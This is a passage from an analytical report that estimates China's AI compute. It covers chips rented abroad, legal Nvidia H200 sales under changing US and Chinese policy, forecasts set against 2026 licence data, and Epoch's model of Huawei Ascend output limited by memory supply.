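- Without sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, about 16 million remain.
- Without the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI laboratories, about 11 million remain.
- After King sorts through the buyers that Epoch groups as "Other", about 9 million remain.

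The figure of 9 million H100e covers all the compute that anyone in the world could rent, so China could use that much only if no other customer rented any. King considers the figure far out of line with the reported deals and thinks the true number is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

That may be too low, because it counts only reported deals and reporters may have missed many others. Epoch multiplied the total from its smuggling cases by four for this reason, and the same correction would turn 670,000 into 2.7 million. A legal market probably needs a much smaller correction, since public companies discuss large contracts with their investors. The reported total could also overstate current use, because some of the Malaysian capacity is still under construction.

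ChinaTalk does correct for unknown deals. Zakaria's simulation assigns a range to each known cluster and then applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones, which produces his median of about 1.03 million H100e. King's figure of 670,000 is near the bottom of Zakaria's range. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him. He thinks smaller cloud companies are the biggest blind spot. Little is known about rentals inside the United States either, though Tan suspects Chinese companies prefer other countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence on them.

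Zakaria doubts that Chinese laboratories can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. The delay between Beijing and Johor shouldn't matter much when the chips that need to exchange results are all in Johor. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be the larger obstacle, as one ChinaTalk reader suggested.

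### Whose compute is it?

Dividing Epoch's American total by ChinaTalk's Chinese total counts rented chips on both sides, because Epoch assigns chips to their owners and ChinaTalk to their users. Counting each chip once, by user, means moving the rented ones:

ratio = (American-owned chips − chips rented to China) / (chips in China + chips rented to China)

The table applies this to the 14 million H100e held by the five largest American owners and ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. For simplicity, it counts all the rented chips as belonging to those five companies, although some belong to Japanese, Malaysian and smaller American providers.

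| Chips rented to China (H100e) | Ratio by owner | Ratio with rented chips on both sides | Ratio by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670,000 (King, low) | 7.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 1.03 million (ChinaTalk, median) | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk, high) | 7.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 million (King, high) | 7.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At ChinaTalk's median, the double counting adds only about 8% to the ratio. Counting rented chips as Chinese makes a far bigger difference, reducing the American lead from 7.7 to below 5. In the last row, China would have twice as much compute as the five American companies, which is another reason to doubt that the 9 million figure is close to correct. The uncertainty about smuggling has a similar effect. With no rented chips counted, replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's range would give a ratio between 4.7 and 8.4.

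Counting compute by user suits a forecast of what Chinese laboratories can train this year, while counting by owner suits a forecast of what China would have left if Washington cut off access. Tan notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years, so it is almost as dependable as owned hardware while US rules allow it. Nvidia argues that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology, but supporters of restrictions say it mainly helps Chinese companies catch up. When the US extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China's Commerce Ministry retaliated by restricting rare earth exports, partly also in response to tariffs.

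Chinese companies may also run some of the foreign capacity they use. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

The estimates of smuggled and rented chips can overlap too. Nvidia sold the smuggled chips to buyers outside China, so some may still be among the "Other" sales from which King derives the 9 million. The missing Megaspeed chips could fall into either group. They are rented rather than smuggled if Chinese companies use them in a Malaysian data centre that Nvidia didn't list. Counting them as rented would lower the rough diversion estimate from 610,000 to 430,000 H100e and add up to 111,000 to the rented total.

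## Legal chip sales to China and the effect of policy changes

Company accounts and export licences record legal sales, so analysts can count them more accurately than smuggled chips. Future sales are harder to estimate, because officials in Washington or Beijing can allow or block them at short notice.

The sales at stake are also large compared with China's own chip production. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) cited forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that ran from 62,000 to 160,000 B300e, a gap of about 100,000 that reflects analysts' disagreements over factory capacity, yields and memory. In IFP's cautious scenario for sales of Nvidia's B30A, China would buy about 1.1 million B300e in the same year, a figure calculated from IFP's assumptions. A single licensing decision could therefore change China's supply by about eleven times the gap between those forecasts. Epoch later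 estimated Huawei's output at 350,000 B300e, but even with that much higher estimate included, the gap is only about a quarter of the B30A figure.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and eased the restriction in July. By late October, Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying the H20 and another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. Forecasts of Chinese chip imports made in March, June, August and late October would each have had to start from a different policy.

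On 11 August 2025 Trump said he might also allow sales of a better chip, a Blackwell with 30–50% of its performance removed, and Nvidia lobbied for the B30A. The administration refused in November, but on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 instead, so anyone who had taken the refusal as a guide to policy was wrong within weeks. The H200 has about 40% of a B300's arithmetic speed, compared with 50% for the B30A, but CFR notes that it has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

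BIS's January 2026 rule, which opened the H200 to licensing, set conditions beyond the cap on volume, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. The chips were also subject to a 25% tariff when they passed through the country.

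Deliveries were slow to follow licences. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten Chinese companies had clearance by May but none had received a chip. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

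By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong, where those chips were to stay, can't supply the power to run them.

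On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't expect the US to change its policy of allowing H200 sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. US rules therefore still allowed the sales, although Beijing had mostly blocked them.

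### The scenarios for 2026

IFP's paper on the B30A uses a simple model. American companies would produce 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. US buyers would take 75% of the American chips that didn't go to China, and buyers in partner countries would take the rest. If no American chips reached China,

US advantage = (0.75 × 6.89 million) / 167,000 ≈ 31

If smugglers diverted 4% of the American chips, or about 276,000 B300e, the American advantage in new compute would fall to between 11 and 12 times. In its cautious scenario for legal sales, IFP assumed that China would buy 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, based on Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the 2022 controls. The advantage would then be 4 times. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American chip companies also sell to China, China would gain 1.1 times as much new compute as the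 United States.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published on 7 December, a day before Trump's announcement, repeated the exercise for the H200 and H100. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend the same amount as in the B30A scenarios but get 70% as much compute, because H200s cost more for the same training performance. It also assumed that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies. IFP calculated chip volumes from spending, and its cautious scenario comes to roughly two million H200s.

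IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the US advantage from 21x to between 4.0x and 1.3x in FP8. If American companies made full use of Blackwell's FP4 speed, the advantage would fall from 49x to between 6.7x and 2.1x. Allowing exports therefore changes the estimate by a factor of at least five, compared with about two for changing the number format.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, wrote CFR's scenario after the announcement. He assumed Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, which he put at about 9% and 3% of Nvidia's output of computing power. He calculated that the 2026 shipments alone would exceed what China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Split equally, they would give Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance 750,000 chips each. With the 2027 shipments added, each company could build a data centre several times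 the size of xAI's Colossus.

### Grunewald's forecast

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on smuggling, forecast what China would actually acquire in 2026. His central estimate was 320,000 B300e measured by usefulness for training (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000) and 670,000 measured by usefulness for inference. The table applies his approximate shares to the training figure.

| Source of supply | Share | B300e |
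|---|---|---|
| H200s, legally imported | about 60% | about 190,000 |
| Ascends made in China | about 25% | about 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends that foreign factories make illegally for Chinese proxies | the remainder | about 50,000 |

The inference figure is higher partly because an H200 has 60% of a B300's memory bandwidth but only 40% of its speed. This difference can't explain the whole doubling, so he must have made other adjustments.

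Grunewald thought China could make plenty of logic dies but would run short of HBM, which would hold back Ascend production until CXMT expanded in 2027 and 2028. He left out rented chips because the renter doesn't own them. He estimated that 320,000 B300e could train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once. The data centre that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would hold almost that much compute.

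### What reached China

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence data, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had applied to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. The totals include AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200.

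It is less clear how many chips reached mainland China after approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, the range reported for the similar H100, that is 60,000 to 120,000 chips. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to ten, the mainland had received 30,000 to 100,000 chips through these companies.

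The next table puts these figures beside the forecasts. It counts each chip as 0.4 B300e, including AMD's.

| Figure | Chips | B300e |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | about 1.4 million |
| CFR scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 1.2 million |
| IFP cautious H200 scenario for 2026 | about 2 million | about 800,000 |
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | about 350,000 |
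| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| Grunewald's central estimate for H200s in 2026 | about 480,000 | about 190,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | under 200,000 | under 80,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, late July to October 2026 | 60,000–120,000 | 24,000–48,000 |
| Received on the mainland by early November 2026 | perhaps 30,000–100,000 | 12,000–40,000 |

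The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler's testimony also rules out large deliveries to Hong Kong before mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have recorded some of the sales, or the two sources may have overstated the number of chips.

Only 6% to 21% of the H200s that Grunewald expected China to receive have reached the mainland so far. If the Hong Kong chips count too, and there really are 600,000, his estimate was about 25% too low. The mainland count is more relevant to compute because the Hong Kong chips are in storage and can't be used for training there.

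Grunewald's total may still turn out about right. Epoch's estimate of 350,000 B300e for Huawei is more than four times his figure for Chinese-made Ascends, and slightly more than his central estimate for all sources combined. Adding the H200s on the mainland and his figure for smuggling to Epoch's figure gives a little over 400,000 B300e, well inside his interval. He would have overestimated imports and underestimated Huawei, and the errors would have partly cancelled. But Epoch's figure is also an estimate, and he may have counted Ascends at less than their rated speed because they perform poorly in training.

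He also gave little weight to a Chinese refusal. Without any H200s, his other sources add up to about 130,000 B300e, which is below the bottom of his range. So he seems to have put the chance of almost no legal imports at less than about one in ten, even though Beijing had stopped purchases of the H20 only months earlier.

### Conditional forecasts and predictions

IFP and CFR estimated what would follow if China got two or three million H200s, so their figures are conditional forecasts. Grunewald's figure is a prediction, because it includes his judgement about how many chips the two governments would let through.

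Turning conditional forecasts into a prediction requires a probability for each policy:

expected compute = P(sales) × compute with sales + P(no sales) × compute without sales

On IFP's assumptions, China would make 167,000 B300e in 2026 and have about 950,000 if it could also buy H200s under the cautious scenario. Publishing both results with the probability of each policy is more informative than averaging them. If the two policies were equally likely, the average would be about 560,000, which is far from either result.

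China didn't receive three million H200s, so events in 2026 didn't test CFR's forecast of the effect that many would have. The calculation behind the forecast can still be checked against newer data. CFR assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, about 1.65 million H100e over the two years. Epoch's estimate for 2026, which includes other Chinese chipmakers, is about 1.1 million H100e. Three million H200s would still be nearly three times China's own production for the year, so the newer figures support CFR's calculation for 2026.

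Its demand assumption also looks reasonable, since companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips in six months. However, buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need.

A scenario can still mislead if its condition was unlikely and readers take it for a prediction. IFP and CFR also made some ordinary predictions, which did worse than their scenarios. IFP expected China's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink. CFR called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. When Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing still kept most of them out, but it let some in, so IFP was partly right. Both organisations were trying to influence Washington's decision and modelled it in detail, but they paid less attention to whether Beijing would accept the chips.

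### The arguments over selling

Supporters of sales argue that if Nvidia can't sell AI chips to Chinese companies, Huawei will get the money and the customers, and more developers will learn to write software for Huawei's chips. Huang told a podcast in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The United States would therefore not be selling its best hardware.

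IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, so American chips would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei customers by restricting imports. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation. IFP estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster with H200s for about 50% more, and that costs would be about equal for many inference tasks. If memory and packaging were scarce, each H200 made for China could also reduce the supply of Blackwells for everyone else, the risk BIS's supply condition was meant to limit.

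Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. That supports IFP's claim that domestic chips were not meeting demand. But Beijing kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted, which suggests it thought imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, as supporters of sales claim. It may also have worried about relying on a supply that Washington could cut off.

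Security is the other main objection. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, received approval for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. McGuire called this "astonishing". Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of another approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. In response to the licence data, Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

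### Policy after November 2026

Forecasts for the next few years have to make assumptions about several unsettled decisions. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, which may limit what he can promise. Controls could also tighten. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Congress might add the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are, to a defence bill expected to pass in December.

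ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules and is not part of the H200 dispute. If each card has a tenth of an H100's speed, about the most the export threshold allows, 3 million of them would add 300,000 H100e, at least three times the computing power of the H200s known to have reached the mainland. Beijing could still block these orders, as it blocked the H20.

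Blackwell sales would matter far more. One million B300s shipped in 2028 would provide 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times what Epoch expects Huawei to make that year with Chinese memory.

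## Modelling how many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028 comes from a bottom-up model, which starts with the silicon wafers that factories process and works forward to finished chips. A wafer is a disc, usually 300 millimetres across, that holds many copies of one die. An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the modeller calculates how many chips each would allow and takes the smaller number:

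chips allowed by logic = wafers started × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield / logic dies per chip

chips allowed by memory = HBM wafers started × working memory per wafer × share the chipmaker gets / memory per chip

output = smaller of the two × share of assembled packages that work

The dates also need adjusting because a wafer takes months to become part of a chip. Epoch allows five months for memory, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. This lag makes a large difference to the estimate when a factory is expanding quickly.

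### Why large dies fail more often

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If they are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch uses the Kirin 9020, a Huawei smartphone processor with an area of 137 mm², to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of Kirin dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies with the same density of defects would work. The larger die covers the same area as 5.8 Kirins, and all of it has to be free of defects, so its yield is 0.7 to the power of 5.8.

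The table applies the same defect density to Huawei's AI chips. The number of dies per wafer is estimated with a standard approximation that allows for the partial dies lost at the edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 460 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
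| Largest practical die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At two dies per chip, one wafer would supply seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. Although the 950 is slower, a wafer of its dies would provide about 13 H100 equivalents, compared with fewer than 6 for the 910C. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same strategy of using smaller dies and advanced packaging to get reasonable yields from an older process.

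Huawei's true yields could be quite different from the 70% that Epoch assumes. They could be lower because SMIC makes the 950 on its most advanced process, where defects may be more common, or higher because chipmakers can often still use a faulty die by switching off the damaged part.

### Logic dies from SMIC and TSMC

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues gave the most detailed public estimate of SMIC's capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, September 2025). They put its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative.

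The 1.07 million 950-series chips that Epoch expects in 2026 need 2.14 million working logic dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, that takes about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month, which is 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. At half that yield, it would still take only 12%. Patel and colleagues similarly concluded that SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies with less than a tenth of its capacity, and that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month. They probably meant per year, since 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked.

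Others think logic is scarcer. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes older processes that AI chips don't use. Both views could be right, because SMIC also makes smartphone processors, whose small dies are more profitable, and smaller AI chip designers may struggle to get wafers even if Huawei has enough.

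Huawei had a second source of logic dies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that a Chinese proxy company obtained about 3 million 7-nanometre dies for Huawei from TSMC, in breach of export controls, and estimates that they are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Three million dies would make either 3 million 910Bs, equivalent to about 960,000 H100s, or 1.5 million 910Cs, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s before packaging losses.

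Patel and colleagues put the count slightly lower, at 2.9 million dies. Epoch reports that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, or about $170 per die. SemiAnalysis's shipment figures imply that the Ascends Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC dies could have supplied all of them. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

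### Memory from the stockpile and from CXMT

Huawei's memory also came largely from abroad. The US controls of December 2024 did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million memory stacks to China, 7 million of them that month, and that other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for 1.6 million chips if none are wasted.

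To estimate how much was left for 2026, Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, that each stack holds 16 GB, and that 80% of packages work:

Huawei's stockpile = 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) / 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

910Cs from the remainder = 45 million GB × 0.8 / 128 GB ≈ 280,000

The result is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so a small error in either can change it considerably. The difference would be enough to make about 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, and about 410,000 if it got 90%.

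Smuggled memory is harder still to estimate. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, of selling restricted HBM to China, because their revenue rose sharply. Epoch assumes that revenue above their usual level came from smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per GB. This adds enough memory for 150,000 910Cs, from memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had publicly described the scheme, believed in September 2025 that the two companies' shipments had stopped, though they thought there could be other sources.

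Future supply depends mostly on CXMT, which mainly makes ordinary memory (DRAM). Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. It treats each figure as the rate at the end of the year, which also lowers the estimate because the rate is lower for most of the year. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes steady growth during each year.

| Year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | Wafers started in time for that year's chips |
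|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | about 100,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | about 390,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | about 730,000 |

Making 30,000 wafers a month all year would give 360,000 for 2026, more than three times as many. Epoch reports that its two timing adjustments together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers expand. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. This gives Huawei enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or fewer than three chips per wafer in Huawei's share.

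One reason for the low number is that a stack works only if every layer and connection does. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. For a stack of eight layers, those yields imply success rates of about 84% and 96% per layer. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it could get 2 to 3.5 times as much HBM3E from the same wafers.

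CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months of that report. A month later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips would require nearly a million working stacks, so it now looks high, though Downing may not count a million stacks as volume production. Losing all 240,000 chips would lower Epoch's total for Huawei in 2026 by about 14%. The loss would matter more for later years, because the whole expansion would start late.

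Prices also suggest that memory is scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. That is nearly double the $20,000 Epoch assumed. But the price rise doesn't show how much of the shortage is specific to China, because memory has become expensive everywhere. SK Hynix had an operating margin of almost 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

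### Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory

Epoch assigns each supply of memory to the chip that can use it. For example, the stockpile is mostly an older type of HBM that fits the 910C but not the 950DT. The estimate below uses the earlier conversion factors of about 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
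| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

This is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch estimates for Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. Only 14% of Huawei's compute depends on Chinese HBM, while about 43% depends on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

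The largest item in Epoch's estimate, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans, not from the model. Epoch then judged that CXMT could supply the memory. It notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of Epoch's total already comes from Huawei's reported plans, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

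It is also uncertain what memory the 950PR uses. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news article, both versions of the 950 already use Huawei's own HBM. Epoch infers that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper, because the chip has low bandwidth and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Downing notes that Huawei hasn't named a supplier. If the 950PR did need true HBM, Chinese factories couldn't make enough for anywhere near 750,000 chips.

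### SemiAnalysis's model a year earlier

Patel and colleagues also concluded that memory would limit Huawei in 2026, but their forecast was much lower. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million without the memory limit.

| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Epoch, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
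| Chips with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 240,000 950DTs |
| Chinese HBM in those chips | 32–38 million GB | 23 million GB |
| Chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM | none | 510,000 |
| Chips with low-bandwidth memory | none | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Total in H100e | 200,000–240,000 | 880,000 |

Although the chip counts in the first row are close, Patel and colleagues expected 40% to 65% more Chinese memory than Epoch did. Their total was much lower because they expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no smuggling. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, its chip for prefill.

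How long the memory stockpile lasts depends on how many older chips used it. Epoch subtracts 300,000 910Bs for late 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated about 650,000 Ascend chips other than 910Cs for all of 2024 and 2025, counting all the 2024 chips as 910Bs. With SemiAnalysis's higher figures, Epoch's formula leaves enough memory for only about 60,000 910Cs in 2026, instead of 280,000. Some of the early 910Bs probably used memory bought before the stockpile, so the true number of 910Cs may lie in between.

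Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, based on Bloomberg's reporting, says Huawei planned to roughly double its 910C production to 600,000 in 2026. That is more than Epoch expects, but it implies only about 300,000 in 2025, half of what Epoch and SemiAnalysis estimated. Either the plan and the estimates count different things or one of them is badly wrong.

### Chinese memory alone in 2028 and 2030

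The stockpile will soon be gone, and Epoch doubts that smuggling can grow much, so its longer forecast counts only memory from CXMT and XMC. In that forecast, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch's intervals are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia makes over 20 times as much as Huawei.

Epoch then supposes that in 2028 Huawei also smuggles ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply. That would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which Epoch considers implausible. A rough calculation using the planned Ascend 960 gives a similar cost. Each chip has 288 GB of memory and about 1 H100e of computing power, so ten million would need 2.9 billion GB, costing about $43 billion.

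Epoch's 2030 scenario is deliberately optimistic about Chinese production. It assumes that Chinese memory makers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, compared with some estimates of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the rate at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. Nvidia will presumably keep growing, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in 2030.

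The increase from about 1 million H100e in 2028 has two main causes. HBM wafers grow about five and a half times, and the Ascend 980, which Epoch uses for its 2030 case, does about three times as much arithmetic per GB of memory as the 960. Epoch had to guess the 980's specifications. It assumed 16 PFLOPS in FP4, which would normally mean 8 in FP8, but Huawei's plan gives 7.2 in FP8. Using Huawei's figure would reduce the 2030 result by about 10%.

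The 2030 case and the smuggling case may also need more logic dies than SMIC can make. At the 950's speed per unit of area, one H100e needs about 1,600 mm² of working silicon. With the yields calculated above, 11 million H100e would require about 72,000 wafers a month, nearly all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. The 2030 case would require 65,000 to 98,000 a month, even if SMIC's next process fits 20% more transistors into the same area. SMIC and Huawei could add factories or improve yields by then. If they don't, logic dies would limit production, and Epoch acknowledges that its memory-based figures would then be upper bounds.

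### Memory supply and compute per gigabyte

Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per GB of HBM

For 2026, counting only Huawei's Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each GB, so it has nearly 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, because CXMT starts more wafers and more of its stacks work, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB grows to 9 times, so the total gap is about 100 times. Doubling Huawei's memory would still double its output, but its chips' lower compute per GB would limit it about as much as its memory supply.

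Part of that handicap comes from Huawei's own design choices. The 950DT that Epoch models for 2026 has 96 GB of memory for 0.5 H100e, while the 960 has 288 GB for 1 H100e. The memory in one 960 could supply three 950DTs, which together would do 50% more arithmetic. Huawei wants more memory on each chip because large models need it, but when memory is scarce, the newer chip lowers the national total in H100e. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Launching it early would reduce Huawei's output in H100e unless its memory supply also grows.

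Forecasts of the gap depend on how much memory Nvidia puts on each chip, which it hasn't announced. Epoch assumes 256 GB for the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, but the figure was 1 TB in early reports and as little as 192 GB in recent ones. A 1 TB chip would use four times as much memory as Epoch assumes, so Nvidia could make far fewer of them and its lead over Huawei might shrink to between 25 and 50 times.

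The gap in memory bandwidth is narrower and can be broken down the same way. Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per GB than Nvidia's in 2026, but a third as much in 2028.

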